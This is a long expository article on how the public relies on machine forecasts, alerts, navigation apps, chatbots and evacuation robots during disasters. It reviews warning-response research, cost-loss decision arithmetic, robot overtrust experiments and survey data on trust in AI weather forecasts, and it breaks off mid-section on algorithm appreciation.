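# Public reliance on automated forecasts and machine advice in disasters

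## How emergency warnings work and where machines enter

An emergency warning tells people in danger about a hazard and what they can do to avoid harm. In most countries, the law makes a particular public body responsible for issuing warnings about each kind of hazard, such as the national weather service for storms. A warning from that body is an *official warning*. Computers have done part of this work for decades, mainly by forecasting the weather. They now do more of it, including communicating directly with the public. Software sends earthquake alerts to phones without waiting for a seismologist, navigation apps steer drivers around fires, and chatbots answer people who ask whether they should leave.

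*Machine advice* is any forecast, alert, route or recommendation that a computer system produces or words, whether or not a person passes it on. People who receive it must decide whether to take *protective action*, which is anything they do to avoid harm, such as evacuating, sheltering indoors or getting under a table. They may have days or only a few seconds to decide. Forecasts of storms, floods, fires and earthquakes reach the public as machine advice. Forecasts of hunger and conflict go mainly to governments and aid agencies, so ordinary people seldom have to decide whether to rely on them.

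### From detection to the front door

*The social psychology of public response to warnings* (Mileti and Peek, 2000) divides a warning system into three parts: detection of the hazard, management of the emergency, and the response of the public. The paper is about nuclear power plants, where the engineers who detect trouble do not warn nearby families directly. State, city or county officials usually decide whether to issue a warning. Warnings for most other hazards work in much the same way.

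The steps are slowest for a hurricane. Satellites and aircraft detect the storm, and computer models forecast its path. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center compare the models, write the official forecast and decide whether to issue a warning, while state and local officials decide whether to order an evacuation. Someone writes the message, broadcasters and phone networks deliver it, and each household decides what to do. The time between a forecast or warning and the event is the *lead time*, and for a hurricane it is measured in days.

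Warnings are easy to word badly. Some people who hear only the word "evacuate" will go no further than the front yard. Mileti and Peek list five things a message should contain: the hazard and how it can hurt people, the places at risk, what to do, how much time remains, and who the message is from.

Warnings also fail to reach people for more mundane reasons. *The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) describes a tornado at Saragosa, Texas, where an English-language radio station broadcast the warnings while many residents were listening to Spanish-language stations. Mountains block the government's weather radio signal along parts of the Oregon coast. When the Marshall Fire burned into suburbs near Boulder, Colorado, in December 2021, the sheriff's office sent its first evacuation orders by phone and email to residents who had opted in to the system, according to *Pet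 Loss in an Urban Firestorm*, a study of pet owners in the fire. Some people at work learned of the fire from the news or by word of mouth, after evacuees had already filled the roads. One man trying to get home to his cat spent nearly two hours on a drive that normally takes 15 to 20 minutes, then found his street closed.

Hoffmann, Ebert and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Using value chain approaches to evaluate the end-to-end warning chain* that even the best possible forecast is essentially useless if communication breaks down between any two groups in the warning chain, because the forecast's value lies in the recipient's decision. A better forecast model improves only one link in that chain.

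### Where machines enter

In hurricane forecasting, the public usually gets machine output through a human forecaster. According to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, the National Hurricane Center had used some AI tools for many years, and during the 2025 season it began using a new generation of AI weather models to help prepare its official forecasts. A *physics-based model* starts from the present state of the atmosphere and solves the equations of motion, heat and moisture on a supercomputer. An *AI forecast model* starts from the same state but applies relationships learned from decades of past weather, which takes far less computing. This makes it practical to run a very large *ensemble*, a set of many forecasts of the same event with small differences between them. The spread of the forecasts shows the uncertainty.

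The two kinds of model also make different errors, so a forecaster benefits from having both. Hogsett argues that experts must still weigh the models and give the public one coherent message. Hogsett also calls the official forecast more skilful than any single model, but Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind's model had beaten the official storm-track forecasts at most lead times for a second year, by as much as 30% at five days.

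Earthquake alerts are automated because there is no time for a forecaster to review them. Sensors near the fault detect the first waves, software estimates the earthquake's size and location and how strongly the ground will shake at each distance, and an alert goes to places where the expected shaking passes a set threshold. Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019), in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, point out that neither scientists nor emergency managers can approve an alert before it goes out. For the large earthquakes in Türkiye in February 2023, the simulations in *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* gave at most 20 to 30 seconds of warning in strongly shaken areas. People can exercise judgement only beforehand, when they choose the threshold.

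Navigation apps direct people's movements, often without mentioning a hazard. In December 2017 the Los Angeles police told drivers near the Skirball Fire not to use them, because the apps had sent some people trying to avoid the fire into burning neighbourhoods under evacuation orders (LAist, 2017). The apps had traffic data but too little information about the fire. Google, which owns the navigation app Waze, now says that Waze routes drivers around an evacuation zone by default if it has the zone's boundaries in advance. Drivers can still choose a faster road through the zone unless Waze shows the road as closed, and Google says that nothing can substitute for their judgement. Google Maps shows an alert when a chosen route enters an area hit by a wildfire, flood or earthquake.

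A chatbot answers a user's question on the spot, sometimes wrongly, and usually no official sees the answer before the user does. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025) reviews 51 studies of people working with AI in disasters. The systems it describes include a language model that drafts response plans for emergency staff to check and another tool whose chatbot talks directly to affected people. Staff can catch an error in a draft plan before it hurts anyone, but the person at risk may be the only one who checks the chatbot's answers.

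### How people decide

Researchers have found that panic is rare in disasters. Lindell and Perry read the evidence as showing that people respond badly more often because they lack information than because they cannot think clearly. Mileti and Peek note that the belief that people will panic is itself harmful, because officials who hold it withhold information.

Lindell and Perry's Protective Action Decision Model, one of the main accounts of how people respond to warnings, draws on decades of research into floods, hurricanes, eruptions and chemical and nuclear accidents. A person first has to receive a warning, notice it and understand it. People can interpret the same words differently. According to Mileti and Peek, some hear a 50% probability as near certainty and others as rather unlikely. The person then asks whether the threat is real, and tends to keep treating the surroundings as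 normal despite evidence that they are not. Even people who believe a warning must see the threat as personal before they act, since a resident can accept that the river will flood but expect it to affect only other people's streets. They then consider what could be done, which option is best and whether it must be done now.

At any of these points, people who cannot answer the question look for more information. They ring relatives, watch whether the neighbours are packing, and turn on the television. Researchers call this *milling*, and it is normal. Mileti and Peek say that people may wait for a second, third or fourth official warning before they respond.

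Checking a warning uses up lead time. In many disasters callers overload the telephone network, so confirmation takes longest when demand for it is highest. Hurricane evacuees who wait until the last minute face worse weather and heavier traffic, and Lindell and Perry observe that people fail to allow for how much both will slow them down. A vague message prolongs the checking, because each search can raise new doubts, and people may keep searching until they have no time left to act.

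Better wording can shorten the time people spend seeking confirmation before they act. *Milling and Public Warnings* (Wood, Mileti and colleagues, 2017) compared messages of different lengths and found that longer ones reduced people's inclination to search for more information and confirm the warning. The study measured what respondents intended to do, which is weaker evidence than what people do in a real emergency, but the result fits older research and goes against the habit of keeping warnings short.

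More time to check a machine's advice can also help people catch its errors. Domfeh and Dancy describe experiments by Rastogi and colleagues in which people worked with an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Participants disagreed with its wrong predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds to decide and 67% of the time when they had 25 seconds.

Lindell and Perry acknowledge that few people go through every step in order, and that a source with extreme credibility or power may get immediate compliance without explanation. This exception is important for machine advice because someone who obeys an alert at once saves the minutes others spend on the phone, but gives up the chance to notice that the alert is mistaken. Much of the research behind the model also dates from an age of sirens, radio and television, so newer evidence is needed to show how far people treat an app or a chatbot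 as they would a sheriff or a neighbour.

### Trust and reliance

*Trust* is a person's willingness to depend on a source, which researchers usually measure by asking people about it. *Reliance* is what the person does with the advice, which researchers measure by observing behaviour. Raees and Papangelis (2026) make the same distinction in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and argue that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

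Suppose two drivers each give a navigation app eight out of ten for trust, and the app offers each of them ten routes in a fire, two of which lead towards the flames. One driver follows all ten. The other sees smoke ahead and turns back on those two. The survey scores are identical, and only one of the drivers is in danger. The mismatch runs the other way too, since a person with little faith in an app may follow it for lack of any other guide. Even the answers are unstable: at a 2026 conference on weather and society, which WMO's *Building weather services for everyone* (2026) summarises, participants warned that the phrasing of a survey question can shape the reply, and that weather services risk building policy on flaws in their own surveys. (WMO is the World Meteorological Organization, the United Nations' weather agency.)

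Lindell and Perry list people who wanted to evacuate but had no car, no safe route or nowhere to go. An observer who assumes that everyone who stayed behind ignored the warning would misclassify them.

*Over-reliance* means following machine advice when it is wrong or when better information is available. *Under-reliance* means ignoring correct advice or delaying acting on it. Raees and Papangelis found only 22 studies since 2018 that measured these objectively and met their other criteria, and 20 of those used novices; the fields they list are education, business and leisure. In that research the experimenter usually knows which answers are correct. Disaster forecasts are harder to score. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of flooding and the river stays within its banks, neither the forecast nor a family's decision to leave was wrong. *Calibrated reliance* therefore means following advice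 to the degree that its reliability and the stakes justify, judged by what a person could know at the time.

### Four outcomes and a rule for acting

Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, sets out the four possible outcomes of a warning system and the cost of each, assuming that people act if and only if they get a warning.

| | The event happens | The event does not happen |
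|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Hit: the cost of acting | False alarm: the cost of acting |
| **No warning** | Missed event: the full loss | Correct silence: nothing |

Call the cost of acting *C*, the loss that acting avoids *L*, and the probability of the event *p*. A person who acts pays *C* whatever happens. A person who waits loses *L* if the event comes and nothing if it does not, which makes an average loss of *p* × *L*. Acting is the cheaper course when *C* is less than *p* × *L*, or, dividing both sides by *L*, when

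*p* > *C* / *L*

Under the *cost-loss rule*, a family should leave home when the probability of disaster is higher than the cost of leaving divided by the loss that leaving would avoid. If leaving costs 1,000 dollars and avoids a loss of 50,000, the threshold is 1,000 / 50,000, or 2%. At a 5% probability, staying costs 2,500 dollars on average, compared with 1,000 for leaving. At 1%, staying costs 500 on average, so the family should stay. A family that leaves every time the probability reaches 5% will return to an undamaged house 19 times in 20, but will still be better off than if it had always stayed.

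The rule also gives a way to compare warning systems. Suppose the same family faces 100 threatening storms, four of which would each destroy 50,000 dollars' worth of property if the family stayed. Without forecasts, the family does best to leave every time, which costs 100,000 dollars at 1,000 dollars a trip, while always staying would cost 200,000. With a warning service that catches three of the four storms and raises 10 false alarms, the family pays for thirteen trips and one disaster, or 63,000 dollars. A service that catches all four but raises 40 false alarms costs the family only 44,000, because catching the fourth storm saves 49,000 dollars, enough to cover 49 needless trips.

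Forecasters use this arithmetic to judge new models. *GenCast* (2023), which introduced an AI weather model, and *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which covers a model for extreme rain in the next six hours, both estimate the probability of an event as the share of forecasts in an ensemble that predict it. If 10 of 50 forecasts show heavy rain, the probability is 20%. Both papers score the model by its *relative economic value*, on a scale where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is the best a user could do from past climate alone. The two imaginary services score about 0.39 and 0.58, and the service with four times as many false alarms has the higher score.

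Few families would put up with 40 unnecessary evacuations. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith illustrate the problem with Aesop's shepherd, pricing an hour's work by six villagers at 60 dollars and the loss of three sheep at 600. Under the cost-loss rule, the boy should cry wolf whenever the probability of a wolf exceeds 10%, even if as many as nine cries in ten prove false. But the villagers stopped coming after far fewer false alarms. Roulston and Smith call the rule prescriptive, meaning that it sets out what people should do, and a warning service that assumes people will follow it may be wrong.

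The probability at which an action is justified depends on what the action costs and how much loss it could prevent. Minson and colleagues observe that getting under a table takes only a few seconds, while a falling bookcase can do serious harm. If those seconds are worth $1 and the injury would cost $10,000, the threshold for taking cover is 0.01%. An emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor costs more than $250 million, so only a high probability of damage could justify one. A 1% chance of disaster can therefore justify taking cover but not leaving town. Minson and colleagues also considered a user for whom damage costs 100 times as much as acting. Acting only when damaging shaking was at least 50% likely cut that user's losses by 28%. Lowering the threshold to 5% cut them by 80%, although 79% of the alerts were then false.

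People differ in the same way. Leaving is harder for someone who will lose a week's wages or has a bedridden parent to move, yet a county-wide evacuation order applies one threshold to everybody. The avoidable loss also shrinks as time passes. If the family spends an hour checking and can then save only half of the 50,000 dollars, its threshold doubles to 4%. The rule also works with averages, which is little help to a household that one uninsured loss would ruin. In Stephenson's example, where the event comes on one day in 30 and acting costs a tenth of the loss, the average loss is lowest when the service raises false alarms on 8% of days without the event. To keep the rare, very large losses as small as possible, the service should accept false alarms on 23% of those days.

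### Three views

People who study machine advice in disasters disagree about whether the public relies on it too much or too little, and about who should correct this. One view is that people follow machines too readily, as volunteers in one experiment did when they followed a faulty robot through a smoke-filled building. Another is that people trust machines too little, and lose lives and property because they doubt advice that is better than their own judgement or delay acting on it. A third is that officials with expertise and legal responsibility should decide what a forecast means before the public acts on it.

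## The view that people follow machines too readily

Paul Robinette, Alan Wagner and Ayanna Howard, roboticists who worked together at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argue that people under threat and short of time defer to machines, even to one they have just seen fail. In a 2024 University of Notre Dame lecture abstract, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, Wagner, now at Pennsylvania State University, restated the view that people tend to "overtrust" robots and rely on them when they should not. The group uses *overtrust* for both a belief and a behaviour, but most of its evidence concerns the behaviour, over-reliance.

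The Georgia Tech team initially worried that people would not follow robots in an emergency. *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* reports that people often stay put when a fire alarm sounds, and that those who do leave sometimes ignore a nearby emergency exit and head for the entrance they know. Crowding at one door can be deadly, and Wagner's *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* gives the example of the 2003 Station nightclub fire, in which 100 people died. Robots stationed in a building could send some of the crowd to other exits, but only if people were willing to follow them.

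### The 2016 experiment

The main evidence for this view is an experiment reported in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). The researchers recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, and told them that a robot would lead them to a meeting room, where they would read an article and answer questions about it. The volunteers knew that the researchers were also testing how well the robot could guide people, but nobody mentioned an emergency.

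The wheeled robot had a sign reading "Emergency Guide Robot" and two arms that ended in lighted wands. A hidden researcher steered it. In the main comparison, the robot led 13 volunteers straight to the meeting room. It led 13 others into the wrong room and circled twice before it reached the right one.

While each volunteer sat reading behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. The volunteer opened the door and saw the smoke and the robot, which was now brightly lit and pointing towards the back of the building. The exit there had no exit sign, and the volunteer had never seen it. The volunteer could also leave through the front door, which had exit signs and was the way they had come in. All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 who had watched it blunder a few minutes earlier. Robinette had expected those 13 to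 ignore it.

The team then used the other 16 volunteers, in three small variants, to look for a failure bad enough to stop people following the robot. Wagner lists an immobilised robot (five people), a robot that gave incorrect guidance during the emergency itself (six people) and a broken robot, which leaves five people for the broken robot. An experimenter told some of the 16 that the robot had broken down. In the incorrect-guidance variant, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit and furniture blocking the way in.

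Robinette gave the overall count in a radio interview, WUSF's *Would You Trust A Robot To Rescue You From A Burning Building?* (2016). Of the 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot, two stayed beside it, and three walked to the front door and asked the experimenter there what was going on. Since all 26 people in the main comparison followed the robot, the five who did not must have been among the 16 in the variants. At most two of the six people directed to the dark room went back the way they had come. Accounts in which every volunteer followed the robot, including Georgia Tech's own, are correct only for the main comparison.

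Afterwards, most participants said they had trusted the robot because they thought it knew more than they did, or that nobody would program it to lead people astray. Few had noticed the exit sign, because they were watching the robot. They also gave the emergency low scores for realism, which is important for interpreting the result.

### How much the experiment proves

The sample was small, but the main result is too lopsided to be an accident. If only half of such people would follow a robot that had just failed, 13 in a row would do so about once in 8,000 tries. If 80% would, it would happen about once in 18. The true share could therefore be a large majority rather than everyone, but it is very unlikely to be a minority. The groups of five and six are too small to show which kind of failure puts people off most.

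A more serious problem is that the volunteers may not have believed the fire was real. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reported that the paper itself raises this possibility, along with the possibilities that they followed the robot out of politeness or thought following it was part of the experiment. Young students may also be unusually trusting of technology. Someone who suspects a drill loses very little by walking to the back door instead of the front, and might look harder for an exit sign in a real fire.

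It is also debatable whether the 26 people made a mistake. The robot pointed them to a real exit, and the smoke was in the hallway they had come in by, which gave them some reason to try another way out. A robot that takes a roundabout route to a meeting room could still have the right location for a fire exit. The dark room, where the advice was plainly wrong, is the clearest test of over-reliance, but only six people faced it. The researchers reported that errors during the emergency were the only thing they found that persuaded people not to follow the robot, so at least some volunteers were still judging what it did.

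### People who stopped following

The same researchers had already found nearly the reverse in a virtual maze. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) asked people recruited online to find their way out against the clock. Before each of two rounds, participants chose whether to use a guide robot. A good robot reached the exit within 30 seconds. One kind of bad robot wandered for 90 seconds before finding it, and another went to a corner with no exit and stopped. The share of people who said they trusted the robot fell by 53% when it performed badly. Reporting trust correlated fairly strongly with choosing to use the robot, at 0.745, where 1 would be a perfect match.

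Pilot tests for that study revealed over-reliance that its main results do not show. In one test, a robot searched the whole maze except the place where the exit was, then started again. Some participants followed it for more than 15 minutes before they realised that it had failed. Others watched a robot drive repeatedly into a wall and did not realise anything was wrong. The researchers dropped these failures because the sessions took too long, and kept the ones that people could recognise. The published fall in trust was therefore measured among people who could see that the robot had failed. In a fire or flood, people may not see the failure until it is too late to do something else.

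Another simulation came closer to the physical experiment. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015), Robinette, Howard and Wagner had a robot lead people through a virtual office to a meeting room, either directly or by looping around another room. A message then told them that a fire alarm was sounding and that they would not survive unless they got out quickly. They had 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while a sign pointed to another about as far away. Of the people the robot had led directly, 71% followed it, compared with 24% of those it had led around the loop.

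That 24% is hard to reconcile with the 13 out of 13 who followed a failed robot in the real building. The Georgia Tech researchers attribute the difference to the lack of a realistic emergency in the simulations. They may be right, since smoke and a loud alarm affect people in ways that a countdown on a screen cannot. But the volunteers in the building did not find the emergency very realistic either. They had also met the researchers in person, so they may have followed the robot partly out of politeness, which is less likely to affect someone doing the task at home. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018) acknowledge in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* that some of their experiments conflict with their risk-based account of trust.

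The repair study also tested whether a short message in a speech bubble could get people to follow the robot again after the detour. An apology or a promise to do better "next time" made no significant difference when it appeared straight after the detour. When a similar message appeared during the emergency, people followed the robot about as often as they followed one that had never made a mistake. So did people who saw the message "This exit is closer". None of them tried to check it, although the two exits were about equally far away.

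This result supports the group's view better than the 24% suggests. People stopped relying on a robot for a good reason, then started again because of a sentence that contained no information about whether it had improved. Robinette and colleagues excluded the 29% of participants who could not correctly identify the message afterwards, so the effect may be smaller in a real evacuation, where many people would miss it. The evidence that timing matters is stronger for the promise than for the apology, because the effects of the early and late apologies did not differ significantly.

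### Why people might defer

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for information oneself. Lewis, Walker and Sycara (2018) divide the resulting mistakes into errors of omission, where a person fails to respond to a critical situation, and errors of commission, where a person follows automated advice without analysing all the available information. They note that both experts and novices make these errors. A resident who stays at home because no alert has arrived, even though smoke is coming over the hill, makes an error of omission. The volunteers who walked past an exit sign while watching the robot came close to an error of commission. But automation bias cannot be the whole explanation, because a general readiness to defer should also have kept people following the failed robot on the screen.

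The Georgia Tech researchers suggest that people saw the robot as an authority figure. It carried an official-looking sign that lit up when the alarm went off, and the people running the building had introduced it as a guide. People in emergencies tend to obey anyone who seems to be in charge. *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023), another paper on evacuation robots, cites research showing that most people comply closely with directions. If that is why people followed the robot, the effect may not be specific to machines, and a confused human steward who looked official might have led just as many people to the back door. The experiment did not test this because it had no human guide for comparison.

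People may comply with machines that have no official standing. Wagner describes an experiment by Booth and colleagues in which a robot asked students to let it into a secure dormitory. When the robot had an excuse, 80% opened the door. Fifteen people later said they had considered that it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in. The students who complied were not in an emergency, as they had no deadline and knew of no threat.

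Time pressure is a third possible explanation, and independent evidence supports it. In experiments by Rastogi and colleagues, people caught fewer of an AI system's errors when they had less time. A person in a smoky corridor may feel there is no time to check. Yet the participants in the virtual office had only 30 seconds to get out, and most of those who had seen the robot fail still abandoned it. A deadline can stop people from looking for new evidence of a fault, but it seems less likely to make them disregard a fault they have already seen.

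The last explanation is that people follow a machine when they have no other guidance. Nayyar and Wagner's *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* tested this online with 480 people in eight groups of 60. A robot first led each person to a meeting room, either directly or in a figure of eight around an office. An emergency then began, and participants had 40 seconds to find an exit, with none in sight. For half of them, a crowd of animated people ran to the left while the robot directed them to the right. The study also compared *shepherding*, in which one robot accompanies the person to the exit, with a *handoff*, in which a stationary robot points to the next robot along the route. The table gives the share of people who followed the robot.

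| | Robot had guided well | Robot had made mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Shepherding, no crowd** | 75% | 60% |
| **Shepherding, crowd going the other way** | 45% | 12% |
| **Handoff, no crowd** | 27% | 19% |
| **Handoff, crowd going the other way** | 2% | 3% |

When there was no crowd to follow, 60% of people went with a shepherding robot that had led them in a figure of eight, but only 12% did when a crowd ran the other way. The robot's record mattered much more when people had an alternative. This may also help explain the 24% in the earlier simulation, where participants could see a sign for another exit, although the two studies differed in other ways. An alternative helps only if people notice it, and while a running crowd is hard to miss, few volunteers in the 2016 experiment saw the building's exit signs.

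*Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) found that people were more likely to go against the crowd if the robot explained its directions. The researchers wanted to get people away from the exit that everyone else was using, and crowds can be wrong. But an explanation, like the message about the closer exit, makes a machine more persuasive whether or not the machine is right.

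The lack of an alternative has the most direct experimental support of the four explanations. It also suggests that, outside the laboratory, people are most likely to follow machines too readily when they have few other sources of information. A household with two days' notice of a hurricane can check a faulty source against television, relatives and what the neighbours are doing, but a driver alone at night on an unfamiliar road may have only a phone.

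### Later evacuations

The group has since repeated the physical experiment on a larger scale. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) exposed 112 unsuspecting people, some alone and some in groups, to a smoke alarm and had robots offer to lead them to a distant and less familiar exit. About 95% followed. This removes much of the worry about sample size, at least on whether people will follow a robot during an alarm.

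The number of people who followed the robot does not show whether they followed too readily. Walking to a farther exit is a mistake if the nearest one is clear, but it may save a life if the nearest one is blocked or jammed with people, and an evacuee in a corridor usually cannot tell which is the case. The willingness to follow that the group calls overtrust would also make a working robot useful. Distinguishing overtrust from useful trust requires an experiment in which the advice is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, with clues that would let an attentive person tell the difference.

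Staging an emergency evacuation in a real building is difficult because researchers have to deceive people, frighten them a little and keep them safe. Wagner's group has therefore turned to virtual reality, and *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) notes that the earlier work left many factors unexplored. To check the method, *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* repeated a physical evacuation experiment in a headset. Choice of exit, evacuation time and trust in the robot were all close to the original results. This weakens the objection that headset studies are only simulations, but it does not explain why people using ordinary screens stopped relying on a robot after it failed.

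*Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) cites overtrust and legal liability as reasons to build robots that stay out of evacuees' way rather than guide them. Wagner is still pursuing guide robots. A project described in Penn State's *CAREER* aims to build robots that can detect when someone trusts them too much. The project has $500,000 in public funding and runs until May 2027.

### Navigation apps in fires and floods

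Navigation apps are far more widely used than evacuation robots. In a real emergency, the Skirball Fire of December 2017, the apps led people towards danger, and the Los Angeles police told drivers to stop using them. Only the drivers' behaviour is evidence about reliance, so it needs to be considered separately from what the apps did.

Routing software that measures only congestion can direct drivers down a street that is empty because its residents have just fled a fire. The software may be working as its designers intended, but the design is flawed because it doesn't account for the fire.

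Much less is known about the drivers. Some must have followed the routes, since the police saw a reason to intervene. It is unclear from the warning how many did, how many turned round at the first sight of smoke, or whether anyone drove on past flames because of the app's directions. Those who turned round were relying on the app much as they should, following its advice until they had better information. Only those who carried on would be comparable to the volunteers who headed for the dark room.

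One detail does fit the group's account. Some of these drivers were trying to avoid the fire, so they knew about it and expected the app to have information about it too. The volunteers in the 2016 experiment made the same assumption when they said that the robot knew more than they did. An app's record on ordinary days encourages this assumption. Robinette said in the WUSF interview that people still tend to follow their GPS even though everyone has a story about it going wrong. On a normal day such an error delays a driver by a few minutes and the next route is fine, so it is sensible to keep using the app. But thousands of successful trips to work are little evidence of how the app will perform in a wildfire.

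An app can be wrong about a flooded road in the same way, because a road under water has no queue of cars on it. Drivers may also find water harder to judge than fire, because smoke is visible from a distance, while a flooded dip in the road at night can look like wet tarmac until the car is in it.

Google has since made Waze avoid known evacuation zones by default and added hazard alerts to Google Maps. These changes address the problem in Los Angeles, where the apps lacked information about the hazard, but they still depend on that information arriving in time. If a fire spreads faster than officials can draw evacuation zones, Waze has no zone to avoid, and its users are in much the same position as drivers were in 2017.

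A driver who overrides the app's default route, takes a faster road through the zone and gets into trouble has shown under-reliance, because the app's advice was correct. A count of cars found in the wrong place would not distinguish this driver from one whose app did not have the zone's boundary and sent them there. To tell the two apart, investigators would need to know what each driver's screen showed when they chose the road.

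## The view that people trust machines too little

A driver who ignores correct directions can come to as much harm as one who follows bad ones. Some forecasters expect ignoring good advice to become the bigger danger as AI does more of the forecasting, because the forecasts will improve and people will still hesitate to act on them. Kirstine Dale, chief AI officer at the UK's national weather service, the Met Office, argues in its *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts* that AI improvements lose much of their value if people do not trust the output enough to base decisions on it.

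If people distrust machine warnings, a more accurate forecast could protect fewer of them. Suppose a weather service warns of 80 in every 100 dangerous storms, and 80% of the people in danger act on each warning. On average, 64% of them take protective action before a storm. Now suppose a new AI model catches all 100 storms, but only 40% of people act on its warnings. The average falls to 40%, even though it misses no storms. Since the model's detection can't improve, it would match the weather service only if 64% of people acted on its warnings.

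About 80% of British adults said they would be confident making decisions with physics-based forecasts, compared with about 40% for AI forecasts. If people behave as they answer surveys, the public could be worse off with an AI forecast even when it is the better one.

### The Met Office survey

The figures come from a survey of more than 6,000 UK adults that the Met Office published in 2026. According to the Met Office's *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods*, the survey asked about the physics-based forecasts respondents already knew and AI forecasts they might get in the future. Respondents rated how confident they would be using each kind for everyday and high-stakes decisions, and how accurate they thought each was for daily and severe weather. TechRadar's *Met Office finds most of us still won't trust an AI weather* adds the shares who chose "very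 confident".

| | Physics-based forecasts | AI forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| **Confident making decisions with them** | about 80% | about 40% |
| **"Very confident"** | 30% | 11% |
| **Think they are accurate** | about 78% | about 45% |
| **Don't know how accurate they are** | under 1% | about 20% |

TechRadar gives higher totals for confidence, 87.7% and 49.4%, but the gap between them is almost the same.

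Leaving out people who answered "don't know" narrows the gap in perceived accuracy between physics-based and AI forecasts from 33 points to 23, which is still wide. If a fifth of people had no opinion about AI forecasts, about 56% of those who did have one (45 out of 80) thought the forecasts would be accurate. The equivalent figure for physics-based forecasts is about 79%.

Edward Pope, the lead author, calls the public's attitude "rational scepticism". AI forecasts are not routinely available to the British public, so people have no direct evidence of how well they work, whereas they have decades of experience with conventional forecasts. This reading is fair, because someone who has never knowingly used a product has little reason to say they would rely on it for an important decision. Survey answers could also change quickly once people have some experience with AI forecasts, and the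 Met Office plans to repeat the survey to find out.

Respondents' confidence was about the same for daily and important decisions, although someone deciding whether to evacuate should weigh a forecast differently from someone deciding whether to hang out the washing. They may have been giving their general opinion of AI rather than imagining a particular choice.

Other polls suggest that people's answers depend heavily on the question. Horton (2025), in *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*, reports that only 40% of UK adults trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, and 41% thought AI was dangerous and should not be used there. But in a Pew Research Center poll cited in Cool Your Bytes' *The Great Trust Deficit*, 74% said AI should play at least a small role in forecasting the weather. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*,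 reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found more support for AI that helps people do a job than for AI that seems to replace human judgement. Playing "at least a small role" suggests help, while a forecast "generated" by AI sounds more like replacement, even if a meteorologist would still check it.

### When an official and an AI disagree

People in danger must decide which of several warnings to believe, and they rarely rate a forecasting method in the abstract. *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* comes closer to that decision with two online experiments involving 599 residents of China. The experiments varied whether a warning came from the government or from AI, and whether the two sources agreed.

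Participants trusted government warnings more than AI warnings. Their trust and their intention to protect themselves rose further when both sources gave the same message. A second source that agrees with the first could reduce the time people usually spend seeking confirmation.

When the sources conflicted, *anticipated regret*, the regret people expect to feel if their choice turns out badly, became more important. It contributed to a tendency to follow whichever warning was at the higher level. Suppose the government issues a low-level flood warning and an AI service issues a high-level one. Going by trust alone, people would follow the government, but the regret they expect to feel if they stay at home and the water rises pushes them towards the AI. Low trust in AI would then do less harm than the surveys suggest, because people might still act on the AI's warning. They would be slower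 to believe a correct AI forecast that the danger was smaller than officials thought.

Under the cost-loss rule, following the more alarming source makes sense when protective action takes little money or effort. But the more sources a person follows this way, the more often they will act needlessly. If two independent services each raise a false alarm on 10% of quiet days, a person who always follows the more alarming one will act needlessly on 19% of those days.

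The experiments measured trust and intentions, and none of the participants faced an imminent flood. The preference for government warnings may also depend on what people think of their government. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, asked 55 Colombian psychology and nursing students whether they would consult an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest in each of 30 situations. The students chose adults most often (35% of choices), followed by AI (28%), and those who had less trust in the people on the list were more likely to pick AI. The sample is small and none of the situations was a disaster, but the pattern is plausible. For example, residents who think the county covered up the last chemical leak may prefer a chatbot's answer to the sheriff's.

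### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Psychologists were studying how people choose between human and computer forecasts well before today's AI weather models. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people decide whether to tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. One task was to predict how well business students would do. Before choosing, some participants watched the model make forecasts, some the person, some both and some neither.

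In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants chose between a model's forecasts and a person's. The model was more accurate but made mistakes, and participants who had seen its forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the person. The researchers concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. The resulting tendency to reject an algorithm in favour of a worse human forecaster is called *algorithm aversion*.

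Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Their participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise the estimate. The researchers measured how far each person moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

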